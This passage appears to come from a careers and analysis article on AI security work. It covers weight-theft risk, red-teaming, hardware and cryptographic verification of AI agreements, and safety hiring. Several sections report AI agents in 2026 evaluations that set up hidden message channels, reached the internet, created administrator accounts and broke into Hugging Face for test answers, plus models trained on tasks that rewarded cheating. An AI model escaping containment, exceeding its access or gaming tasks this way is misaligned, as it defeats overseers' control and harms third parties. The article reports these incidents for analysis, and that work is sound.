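
- 10% through the spare copies
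- 5% through a stolen login
- 2% through an employee who deliberately takes the weights
- 2% through a flaw in the main store's software

If these chances are independent, the overall risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98), or 17.9%. The spare copies are the largest source of risk. Deleting them would cut the overall risk to 8.8%, while making the main store's software perfect would cut it only to 16.2%.

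| Measure, in order | Money, excluding salaries | Staff time | Loss of research speed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete spare copies and use one guarded store (SL2) | $20,000 | One engineer for a month | 1% | 9.7% |
| Require a physical security key for logins (SL2) | $2,000 | One engineer for a week | Almost none | 5.9% |
| Let researchers use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult (SL3) | $50,000 | Two engineers full time | 10% | 4.4% |
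| Hire an outside team to attack the system, then fix what it finds (SL3) | $250,000 | One engineer for three months | 4% | 3.5% |

If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the first two measures cost about $110,000 in total and remove 12 percentage points of risk. The other two cost about $1.8 million and remove 2.4 points. Nearly half of the $1.8 million is lost research time, which would not appear in a security budget.

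Whether the team should pay for the last two depends on who bears the damage. If a theft would cost the company $10 million, reducing the risk by 2.4 percentage points is worth $240,000 to it, so it would stop after the first two. If the theft would do $1 billion of damage to everyone else, the same reduction is worth $24 million to them. This is one reason Brundage doubts that companies will fix their security unprompted.

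The example probably overstates how effective security is, because a determined thief who finds one route closed will try another. The percentages would also be useless for a state attacker, which may already own the tools it needs and so spend little extra to attack one more company.

### Testing the defences

Red-teamers attack their own employer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Employers want people who have tested real systems and have a security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail before asking how it works. Red-teamers also need to write clearly, because a finding is of little use unless the engineers who own the system understand and believe it.

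RAND's benchmarks call for harder security tests at each level. SL2 calls for outside reviews and for rewards to people who report flaws. At SL3, the company hires an elite outside team, gives it the design and code, and has it test what an insider could do. By SL4, testers regularly try to extract the model weights.

AI now does some of this work. Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run. People still decide what to test, and in 2026 two companies found that they had given too little attention to their own evaluations.

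### When OpenAI's agents broke out

Incident responders find out what an intruder reached, shut the intruder out and repair the damage. The intruders can be the developer's own models, as they were at OpenAI in July 2026. The job suits people who have handled real breaches and can make decisions with incomplete information.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The AI agents found unapproved ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for answers to their test tasks, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

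According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff had already had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

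On 5 July, after the package service failed under heavy use, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to it until 20 July.

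OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the test carried on. Better detection would not have helped much if the people on call had again let the test continue.

The change to that decision therefore looks at least as important as the new monitoring. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone now has to justify continuing a run rather than stopping it. The company is also spelling out which teams must join a response and who may stop a run or approve a restart.

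A developer that keeps one trained person at a desk at all times must cover 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. OpenAI wants security, safety and research staff to respond together, and staffing a desk for each group would take at least 13 people. Teams can be smaller if staff are on call and can sleep between alerts, but someone must still be able to understand both a network alert and a model's strange behaviour at any hour.

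The clean-up involved executives, lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the package service's developer, as well as the security team. Responders disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another saved version. It was difficult to keep a complete list of models and where they were running, even in an emergency that had the whole company's attention.

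OpenAI also paused some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, though it did not say how many.

### What changed at Anthropic

Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers starting three months before the July incidents, so the move was not a response to them. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using many more autonomous agents.

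The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features.

Much of this work is careful engineering that a good product engineer can probably do with guidance from specialists. A company in a hurry may need a few experts who know what to change and many capable people to make the changes. This makes a sudden increase in security work more manageable than the number of security specialists would suggest, although Anthropic had to delay other projects to achieve one.

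The effort missed evaluations, especially those that other organisations ran. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside organisation's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told they had no internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing, in which testers had deliberately provided internet access.

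In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar criticised how long Anthropic took to discover the incidents. By Anthropic's account, the first happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. The company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Casar's office saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's systems would ever have caught the incidents by themselves. Anthropic had already acknowledged, in a 31 August post cited in the letter, that it generally reviewed only a sample of these records, and only after the fact.

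Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and, briefly, its internal ones. It built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. When outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to verify that each environment is isolated, state clearly what the model may do, and monitor it in real time. Testers should also check that a task has a solution, because models given an impossible one often look for other ways to complete it.

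Someone has to agree on these rules with each partner and check that the partner follows them. Security staff used to handle this as a fairly routine supplier review, but it now requires people who understand how AI evaluations work. The researchers who design the tests also need some security training.

During Anthropic's training, automated monitors flagged some tasks as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed several of the warnings as false alarms, so models kept learning from tasks that rewarded cheating. Someone at OpenAI also judged a warning not serious in June. Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks contributed to the incidents, and it said in a later assessment that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Security staff therefore have to plan for models that behave worse than their test results suggest.

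### How secure are developers now?

The security standard in Anthropic's May 2025 policy did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company, so it was closer to SL3 than to SL4 in RAND's terms. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of models among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically".

The improvements of 2026 move toward what RAND recommends. Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with access to its weights, which is a central part of SL3, but it has not said how many remain, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether even a few dozen would be too many. OpenAI describes two separate layers of network isolation for its riskiest research, mainly to keep agents in. RAND also requires two independent layers at SL3, but a company could contain its agents well and still leave its weights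 exposed to theft.

RAND wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting research methods, but these companies publish little that would let an outsider confirm this. A reasonable guess is that the leading developers have most of the basics and some of SL3. There is no good public evidence that any of them has reached SL4, let alone SL5. Some people are trying to close this gap. For example, 80,000 Hours lists an organisation called SL5 that works directly with frontier companies on security.

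Outside reviews have covered only parts of the problem. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warnings in May and June and most of the response. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, but it was acting as an adviser to the company. In August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR.

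Government teams have also tested some protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that American and British experts "materially improved the security of our systems", though this is the company's own account. The tests concerned safeguards on its models, and a model that refuses dangerous requests can still have badly protected weights.

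Several important claims have no published outside check:

- OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.
- Anthropic says it found no case in recent internal evaluations of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden external resources.
- Anthropic says most teams met its conditions for completing their security work by early summer.
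- Neither company has published an independent test of whether a capable state could steal its weights.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private, since the details of an audit could help an attacker. But they could let a trusted outsider test their defences and publish only the overall result.

Self-reporting can reveal serious problems, but sometimes very late. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The filters were supposed to stop models from helping people build biological weapons, so the failure concerned misuse rather than theft. Still, anyone who relied on the company's public description of its safeguards during that time would have overestimated its protections.

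## What does security expertise add to alignment research and to the checking of agreements?

People with security skills can also do work largely unrelated to guarding a company's secrets. Some researchers believe alignment research needs people who think like security experts. Others want hardware and cryptography specialists to build ways for a developer or a state to show that it is keeping a promise about AI. Zabel and Muehlhauser briefly mentioned both ideas in 2019, attributing them to "some researchers".

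### The case for a security mindset in alignment

Bruce Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security experts think about how to make them fail. Schneier, a security expert, gives the example of a toy ant farm that came with a card buyers filled in with their address to receive live ants. He noticed that the company would send ants to anyone whose address he wrote on it. Some readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another replied that engineers usually ask what a flood or a lightning strike would do, whereas security experts ask what an intelligent person would do on purpose.

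Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied this idea to AI in two fictional dialogues. In the first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10^2300 chance of doing so, and random testing would never reveal the fault. Someone who understands the program might still be able to construct one of the bad inputs.

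Yudkowsky thinks attackers are dangerous more because they search for cases the designers overlooked than because they are hostile. A powerful AI looking for the best way to reach a goal is also searching, and it may find such cases too. Fixing each fault as it appears would not help much if the AI then finds another.

His main software example is a computer that has to check passwords. A cautious programmer worries that an intruder will read the password file, so she encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. If she is still worried, she can encrypt that key and hide a second one. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an intruder may be able to trick it into doing so. A flaw that exposes one hidden key will probably expose the others.

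A better solution is to store only a hash of each password. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two hashes. An intruder who reads the file still does not have a password to type in. The programmer should protect the file anyway, because an intruder could guess weak passwords, but the system's safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

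Yudkowsky wants AI developers to reason in the same way, by writing down why they believe a system is safe and then redesigning it so that the argument needs fewer assumptions. For example, a developer might assume that an AI will not improve much overnight while nobody is watching. Yudkowsky would have the system measure its own improvement and, if it passes a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approves. The developer then doesn't need to guess how fast the system could improve, although the measurement still has to work.

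Small oddities matter more under this approach. *The Security Mindset and “Harmless Failures”*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes companies that sent emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that any replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies, some of which contained bank details and information about military bases in Iraq. The unapproved message board at OpenAI was a similar warning, because it showed that the staff were wrong about how isolated the test was.

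Yudkowsky argues in his second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (MIRI, 2017), that nobody can add security to a finished design and that one adviser with little authority will fail. He says a novel project should have three experienced security professionals with high authority, one of them a cofounder, and should expect to take at least 50% longer or two extra years, whichever is less.

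Yudkowsky thinks good advice multiplies a project's odds of success, so its value depends on where the project starts. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, a fivefold improvement leaves them at 200,000 to 1. The same improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%. On this view, a security expert should join a team that already takes the problem seriously. Yudkowsky gives no data for these figures, and following this recommendation would leave the most careless projects without help.

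It is also unclear how many people could learn to think this way. Schneier suspects that the mindset is much harder to teach than a technical subject such as cryptography, but he praises a University of Washington course in which students reviewed the security of everyday things, such as a garage that returned a student's car after she gave only her last name. Yudkowsky suspects that many people will never acquire the deeper skill. Neither measured how much students improve.

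### Is training a neural network like facing an attacker?

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, by the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), argues that the analogy with computer security misleads people about alignment. He says that few fields resemble computer security and that machine learning is especially unlike it. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. Stitching different models together without retraining often works too, as does doubling a model's size without changing anything else. In cryptography, by contrast, swapping the steps of a procedure usually produces nonsense or a serious security flaw.

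In most of these examples, nobody chose the changes to cause harm. Yudkowsky's program also works on almost every random input, so tolerance of random changes is little evidence of tolerance of carefully selected ones. Research on adversarial robustness, which studies inputs designed to fool a model, is more relevant. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and defeated six completely and a seventh partly. Many of these defences had looked strong because their designers had tested them only against weaker attacks.

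Pope accepts that users can trick a finished model, but his main point is that the training process is not an adversary. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attacks. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^500), and will then reuse whatever worked. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time faces no such attacker, so Pope considers it close to a full solution. He adds that even very moral people would behave badly under some conditions, such as torture, but they try to avoid those conditions, and an AI could do the same.

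However, a 1% failure rate can matter even without an opponent. If developers used this method to train 100 powerful systems and the failures were independent, there would be a 63% chance of at least one bad system. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how much damage the system could do before anyone noticed.

A defender of the analogy could also reply that training does search for something, because it adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, including cheating if a task rewards it. Anthropic's faulty training tasks did reward cheating, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. Pope could fairly say that Anthropic should not have rewarded bad behaviour. But developers can only avoid doing so if they find the faults in their tasks before a model learns to exploit them, and that is a job for people who are good at spotting faults.

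Security experience seems most useful for checking training tasks, designing tests and containing models that may misbehave. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety researchers sometimes unknowingly reinvent existing security ideas. There is much less evidence that a method of teaching values to AI must withstand every conceivable attack. The strictest kind of safety argument would be a mathematical proof that an AI agent stays within agreed limits, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates is 3 to 15 years away.

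### What an inspector would need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, break the checking of an AI agreement down into four questions:

- Did the developer produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims?
- Do those models have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test?
- Is any undeclared work happening in data centres that the inspectors know about?
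- Are there any hidden data centres?

The developer has to answer an inspector's questions without revealing its weights, code or data. For example, it might promise not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation and to release only models that pass a test. A signed hardware report, a tamper-evident seal and a zero-knowledge proof could each help the inspector check part of this promise.

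### Signed hardware reports

A chip can contain a secret key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to extract.

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows only approved control software to run.
2. This software records how much work the chip does, along with hashes of the code, model and data it uses.
3. The chip signs the record with its secret key.
4. The inspector uses a matching public key to check that the record came from that chip and that nobody has changed it.

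Together, the reports could show that the developer used particular code and data to train a model and that the computation stayed below the limit. Baker and colleagues say a limited version already exists as open-source software. They think secure boot might also stop a developer from deleting inconvenient reports.

A valid signature doesn't show that the work was permitted, because a developer could disguise a forbidden model or its data. It also shows nothing about chips that never send reports. If the developer can extract the key or bypass secure boot, it can sign any report.

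The record of such hardware is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for verifying that hardware is trustworthy. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Many of the experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues recommended a part used only for security, which Nvidia's AI chips lack. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

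### Tamper-evident seals

An owner who controls the building could open a device and interfere with its electronics. A tamper-evident enclosure is meant to reveal this. Inspectors check the device, close the enclosure and record the state of its seal. They return later to look for damage or replacement. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample, with the developer's staff accompanying the inspectors to make sure they do not steal or sabotage anything. Nuclear inspections already use similar escorts.

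Suppose a data centre has 1,000 sealed devices and inspectors check 100 at random. If the owner has opened 20 of the 1,000, and inspectors always recognise a broken seal, the inspectors have an 88% chance of finding at least one opened device. If the owner has opened only one, the chance is 10%. Sampling works much better against large-scale cheating than against the theft of a single key. If one stolen key would let the owner forge many reports, inspectors need to check the devices holding such keys far more often.

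An intact seal does not show what the chips computed. It also does not protect against a network attack or a flaw the manufacturer built in before the enclosure was closed.

A seal is most useful when combined with a signed statement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a protected processor that runs an internationally approved filter on a model's inputs and outputs, then signs a statement confirming this. Tamper evidence protects the signing key, and AI chips will not run without the signature. In June 2025, the report rated this design as moderately feasible within one to four years.

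### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. In AI, the secret could be a model's weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a way to prove how a secret model performs on an auditor's test:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer sends a commitment to the weights, a short code that does not reveal them but stops the developer from swapping in different weights later.
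3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them.
4. The developer runs the model and produces a score and a proof.
5. The auditor checks that the committed model really obtained this score.

In symbols, the developer proves that *v* = *L*(*f*(*S*)), where *S* is the set of questions, *f* is the committed model, *L* is the scoring rule and *v* is the score. For texts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), generating the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took less than half a second. The main operations were measured separately, so these times do not show how long a complete audit would take.

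The proof also doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it cannot establish that the developer stayed within a computing limit. It doesn't show that the released model is the one the developer committed to either, unless someone compares the two. A model could also answer the auditor's questions well and behave badly on others.

Proving the training itself is much slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for a small image model. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, partly because it covers only training that adjusts a small set of added weights. Even so, proving 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a different method to prove a model's answers, and one part of its calculation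 needs more than 128 gigabytes of memory when the model represents each token with 512 numbers. Large language models use thousands of numbers per token.

Auditors might soon be able to use proofs for occasional tests of smaller models, but published results are far from a proof of a full training run at a frontier developer.

### Undeclared work and hidden chips

The computing limit in the example would achieve little if the developer could secretly train a second model. In a known data centre, inspectors could compare the declared work with how much electricity the chips used. If the declared work accounts for 70% of the available computing time but power readings suggest the chips were busy for 95% of it, the developer would need to explain the difference. Inspectors could also rerun random segments of the declared training and check whether the results are similar.

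Research on these checks is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, but a real agreement might cover thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches these records. The paper offers only a schematic design and does not address whether the declared work complies with the rules.

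A hidden data centre is harder to monitor because inspectors do not know where to put their equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites evidence that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities with 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where all of them are.

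Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory argue that existing proposals pay too little attention to this problem. They expect that if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the search for hidden facilities will fail before the monitoring of known ones does. Their analysis leaves out political obstacles and consumer chips, both of which could make enforcement harder. Better cryptography would not solve the problem of hidden facilities, so an agreement would also need people who can trace sales, analyse satellite images and protect whistleblowers.

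### The specialists this work needs

The table pairs unfinished tasks, most of them from Baker and colleagues, with the people who seem best suited to them.

| Task | Specialists |
|---|---|
| Check that a manufactured chip matches its published design | Chip designers and people who can reverse-engineer hardware |
| Build simple, open designs for secure boot and key storage | Hardware security engineers and cryptographers |
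| Make enclosures that reveal or prevent tampering | Mechanical and electronic engineers |
| Predict how much power a declared training run should use | Machine learning engineers and experts in electrical measurement |
| Work out from network traffic what a cluster was doing | Network engineers and machine learning engineers |
| Make zero-knowledge proofs fast enough for large models | Cryptographers who can program AI chips |
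| Try to defeat all of these measures | Red-teamers with experience of state attackers |

80,000 Hours says that verification and hardware are among the areas of AI security that most need people. It recommends narrow subfields, such as hardware verification, to newcomers. It lists the think tanks IAPS and CSET, the Institute for Security and Technology, and the company Irregular as places that work on these problems.

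Academic experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. Nvidia had no programme to reward people who reported flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000. People who can attack hardware may well be scarce, but chip companies have not been paying for much of this work. Many jobs in verification may therefore depend on funding from governments and donors.

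They also depend on states wanting an agreement. Baker and colleagues think states will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner. An agreement made in the next year or two would probably rely mostly on these non-technical methods. Someone who trains in hardware verification now is betting that states will still want to limit AI when the technology is ready, although they could also use much of that expertise to protect model weights.

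## Which other skills does work on AI risk need, and which will last?

MATS, a research fellowship programme, has twice asked employers in AI safety what kinds of people they want. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (the first author uses a forum username) held 31 interviews of 30 to 120 minutes with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. Their report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, presents what the anonymous interviewees broadly agreed on, so readers cannot tell how many people held each view or whether those people were hiring. It leaves out governance organisations because MATS was not confident it had enough data on them.

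For the second study, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He also asked about policy jobs, but in fewer interviews. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman did all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

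MATS uses the answers to choose and train its fellows, so it has a practical reason to get them right. But finding demand for trained people probably also helps it raise money from donors such as Coefficient Giving. The interviews are better evidence of which skills employers prefer than of whether those skills are scarce.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The 2024 report sorts researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

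Suppose a team wants to know whether a model lies under pressure. An Iterator might test twenty versions of the question in a week. A Connector might argue that the tests cannot distinguish lying from a mistake, and propose tests that can. An Amplifier might notice that two colleagues are building the same tool and get one of them to stop.

| Employer or funder | Preference in early 2024 | Main reason |
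|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI developers | Iterators, then Amplifiers | They had a long backlog of experiments |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine learning engineers | The founder usually supplied the ideas |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators | They needed managers as they grew |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators, then Connectors | They preferred proposals that built on a few promising existing directions |
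| Universities | Iterators, but with more interest in Connectors than other employers had | They wanted to connect today's models to older work on AI |

Few organisations wanted to hire a Connector unless the person had already produced important ideas. One interviewee complained that there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Meanwhile, many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS.

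In the comments, one of the authors said many interviewees had asked for about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. A commenter from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, replied that a manager was its most important vacancy. Both can be true because, by the author's estimate, one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A team may therefore need fewer managers than Iterators but lose more from lacking a manager.

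Another commenter said asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a serious weakness in the study, because the interviews could easily undervalue people who would found new organisations rather than fill vacancies at existing ones. The authors said they had deliberately avoided commenting much on what new organisations need.

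The types also differ in how people learn the skills. According to the report, organisations often hire Amplifiers who have little background in AI safety, while Iterators from other fields can need six months or more of extra training. Hiring a Connector from outside is nearly impossible, because Connectors develop their ideas through long debate with other people in the field.

### What employers wanted by late 2025

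In the second study, employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. In a comment, MATS said AI developers now wanted people who combined both types, or at least Iterators with exceptional research judgement. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too, especially for people who could turn technical findings into policy.

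Research judgement, which the interviewees called "research taste", is the ability to pick promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and decide what to do first without constant guidance. MATS thinks it may be the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Employers said a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether someone had it or only worked well under close supervision.

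Employers also wanted people who could navigate a large production codebase, the shared code that runs a company's products. Other engineers may depend on that code for years, so a newcomer has to understand what already exists and coordinate changes with several teams, whereas a researcher working alone can write a quick script and discard it after one use. MATS suggests that fellows practise on a shared codebase before they apply for jobs.

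The main gap among candidates for policy work was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Interviewees said people learn much of this only by working in government or under someone who has. Successful candidates could also work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial victories. MATS concluded that a placement in a congressional office or an agency was far more useful than an isolated policy project.

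### Why safety research and product safeguards are separate jobs

The 2025 interviewees described two kinds of technical safety job at frontier developers. Researchers explore new ideas for making models safer. Implementation engineers build those ideas into products, and must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

For example, a researcher might show that a new training method stops a model from explaining how to make a poison. An implementation engineer might then find that the model also refuses to tell a nurse which medicines are dangerous together. The engineer has to fix this without undoing the original improvement, while many other teams are changing the same system. MATS says that nobody can study this work outside a frontier developer and that it requires senior engineering skills that usually take years in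 industry to develop.

Developers therefore tend to give these jobs to engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems and standards. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it temporarily moved product engineers to security work. People leaving a fellowship have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they have a speciality such as model evaluation.

The obvious route for outsiders who want to build safeguards is to take an ordinary engineering job and transfer later. However, the transfer is not guaranteed, and 80,000 Hours advises most people against jobs that speed up AI development.

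### Software engineering, policy, operations and communication

Safety research needs software engineers partly because experiments on very large models are expensive. 80,000 Hours argued this in a career review written when GPT-3 was a leading model. It cited the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, who thought the company's systems researcher could easily make it at least 10% more efficient. That would be worth about $2 million a year to an organisation that spends $20 million a year.

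The review suggested that people could apply directly to AI safety employers if they could fix a bug or write a feature in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. AI agents can now do some of that work, so completing it is probably weaker evidence of a person's own ability than it used to be.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was its head of policy in February 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) covers one part of his work, releasing data on how people use Claude. Anthropic found that Claude helped a person with a task in 57% of use and did the task directly in 43%. Clark explained to the reporter that the difference between the two can be subtle.

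That interview is also an example of communication work, which is often part of another job. MATS says governance work consists largely of explaining technical subjects to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. Junior policy staff need this skill too, although few applicants can expect the influence Clark has as a co-founder.

MATS's own research managers, for example, do operations work. They help fellows with their projects, give career advice and introduce them to other people in the field. Good operations staff can come from outside AI safety, but the 2024 report says it helps if they understand the research and the people who do it.

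### Is AI already replacing junior technical work?

The organisations in the 2025 study expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Some teams at frontier developers said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that agents could now build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of these agents because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agent produced, and someone later had to rewrite it.

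These are the impressions of people who mostly lead teams and were judging the kind of staff they supervise. They may be right, but the study didn't measure how much junior and senior engineers gained from the same tools.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how AI changed the search for security bugs in Firefox. Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025. In April 2026, it fixed 423, including 271 that Mythos had identified for a single release. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20.

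Finding bugs became much easier, which gave people more work to do. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort. Others built the system for running the models, sorted its reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla says every bug needed "care and attention" to fix properly, and it describes long working days over several months.

Good design also proved valuable. After earlier attacks, Mozilla had changed Firefox to block an entire class of attack instead of repairing each weakness separately. Its logs showed the models repeatedly trying that kind of attack and failing. This fits the interviewees' view that judgement about system design will keep its value.

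However, the extra work might not last. Part of it was clearing a backlog of bugs that had built up over decades, and AI may take over more of the fixing as well as the finding. Mozilla reported these figures itself, but it did not make Mythos, and outside engineers can check some of its claims against the sample of bug reports it published.

Anthropic has had a similar experience with ordinary code, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a feature takes six hours to write and four to review, an AI that writes ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 hours to 4.6, which is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant writing would leave four hours of review. Good reviewers therefore become more valuable until AI can review code reliably too.

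### Anthropic's figures on automation

Anthropic also publishes how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude did large chunks under close direction or worked more independently. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

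Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Anthropic may also gain customers and investors if Claude looks capable. The rise is large enough that some real change seems likely, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

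METR (2026) reviewed an earlier attempt, the staff survey on automation in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the number of people surveyed and the wording, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The newer index uses work records, which avoids some of these problems, but nobody has published an independent check of it.

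Supervising AI may not create many new jobs, even if AI does more of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50 reached a person. If each took half a day to examine, five people could handle them all. Building and testing the monitoring system takes additional staff, but that work is more senior.

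### Can AI replace research judgement?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did much of an Iterator's job. The researchers chose ten known faults, such as deceiving users or agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train these faults out of small models. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic.

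1. Five agents read a survey of earlier research and each other's results.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. An automated monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts.
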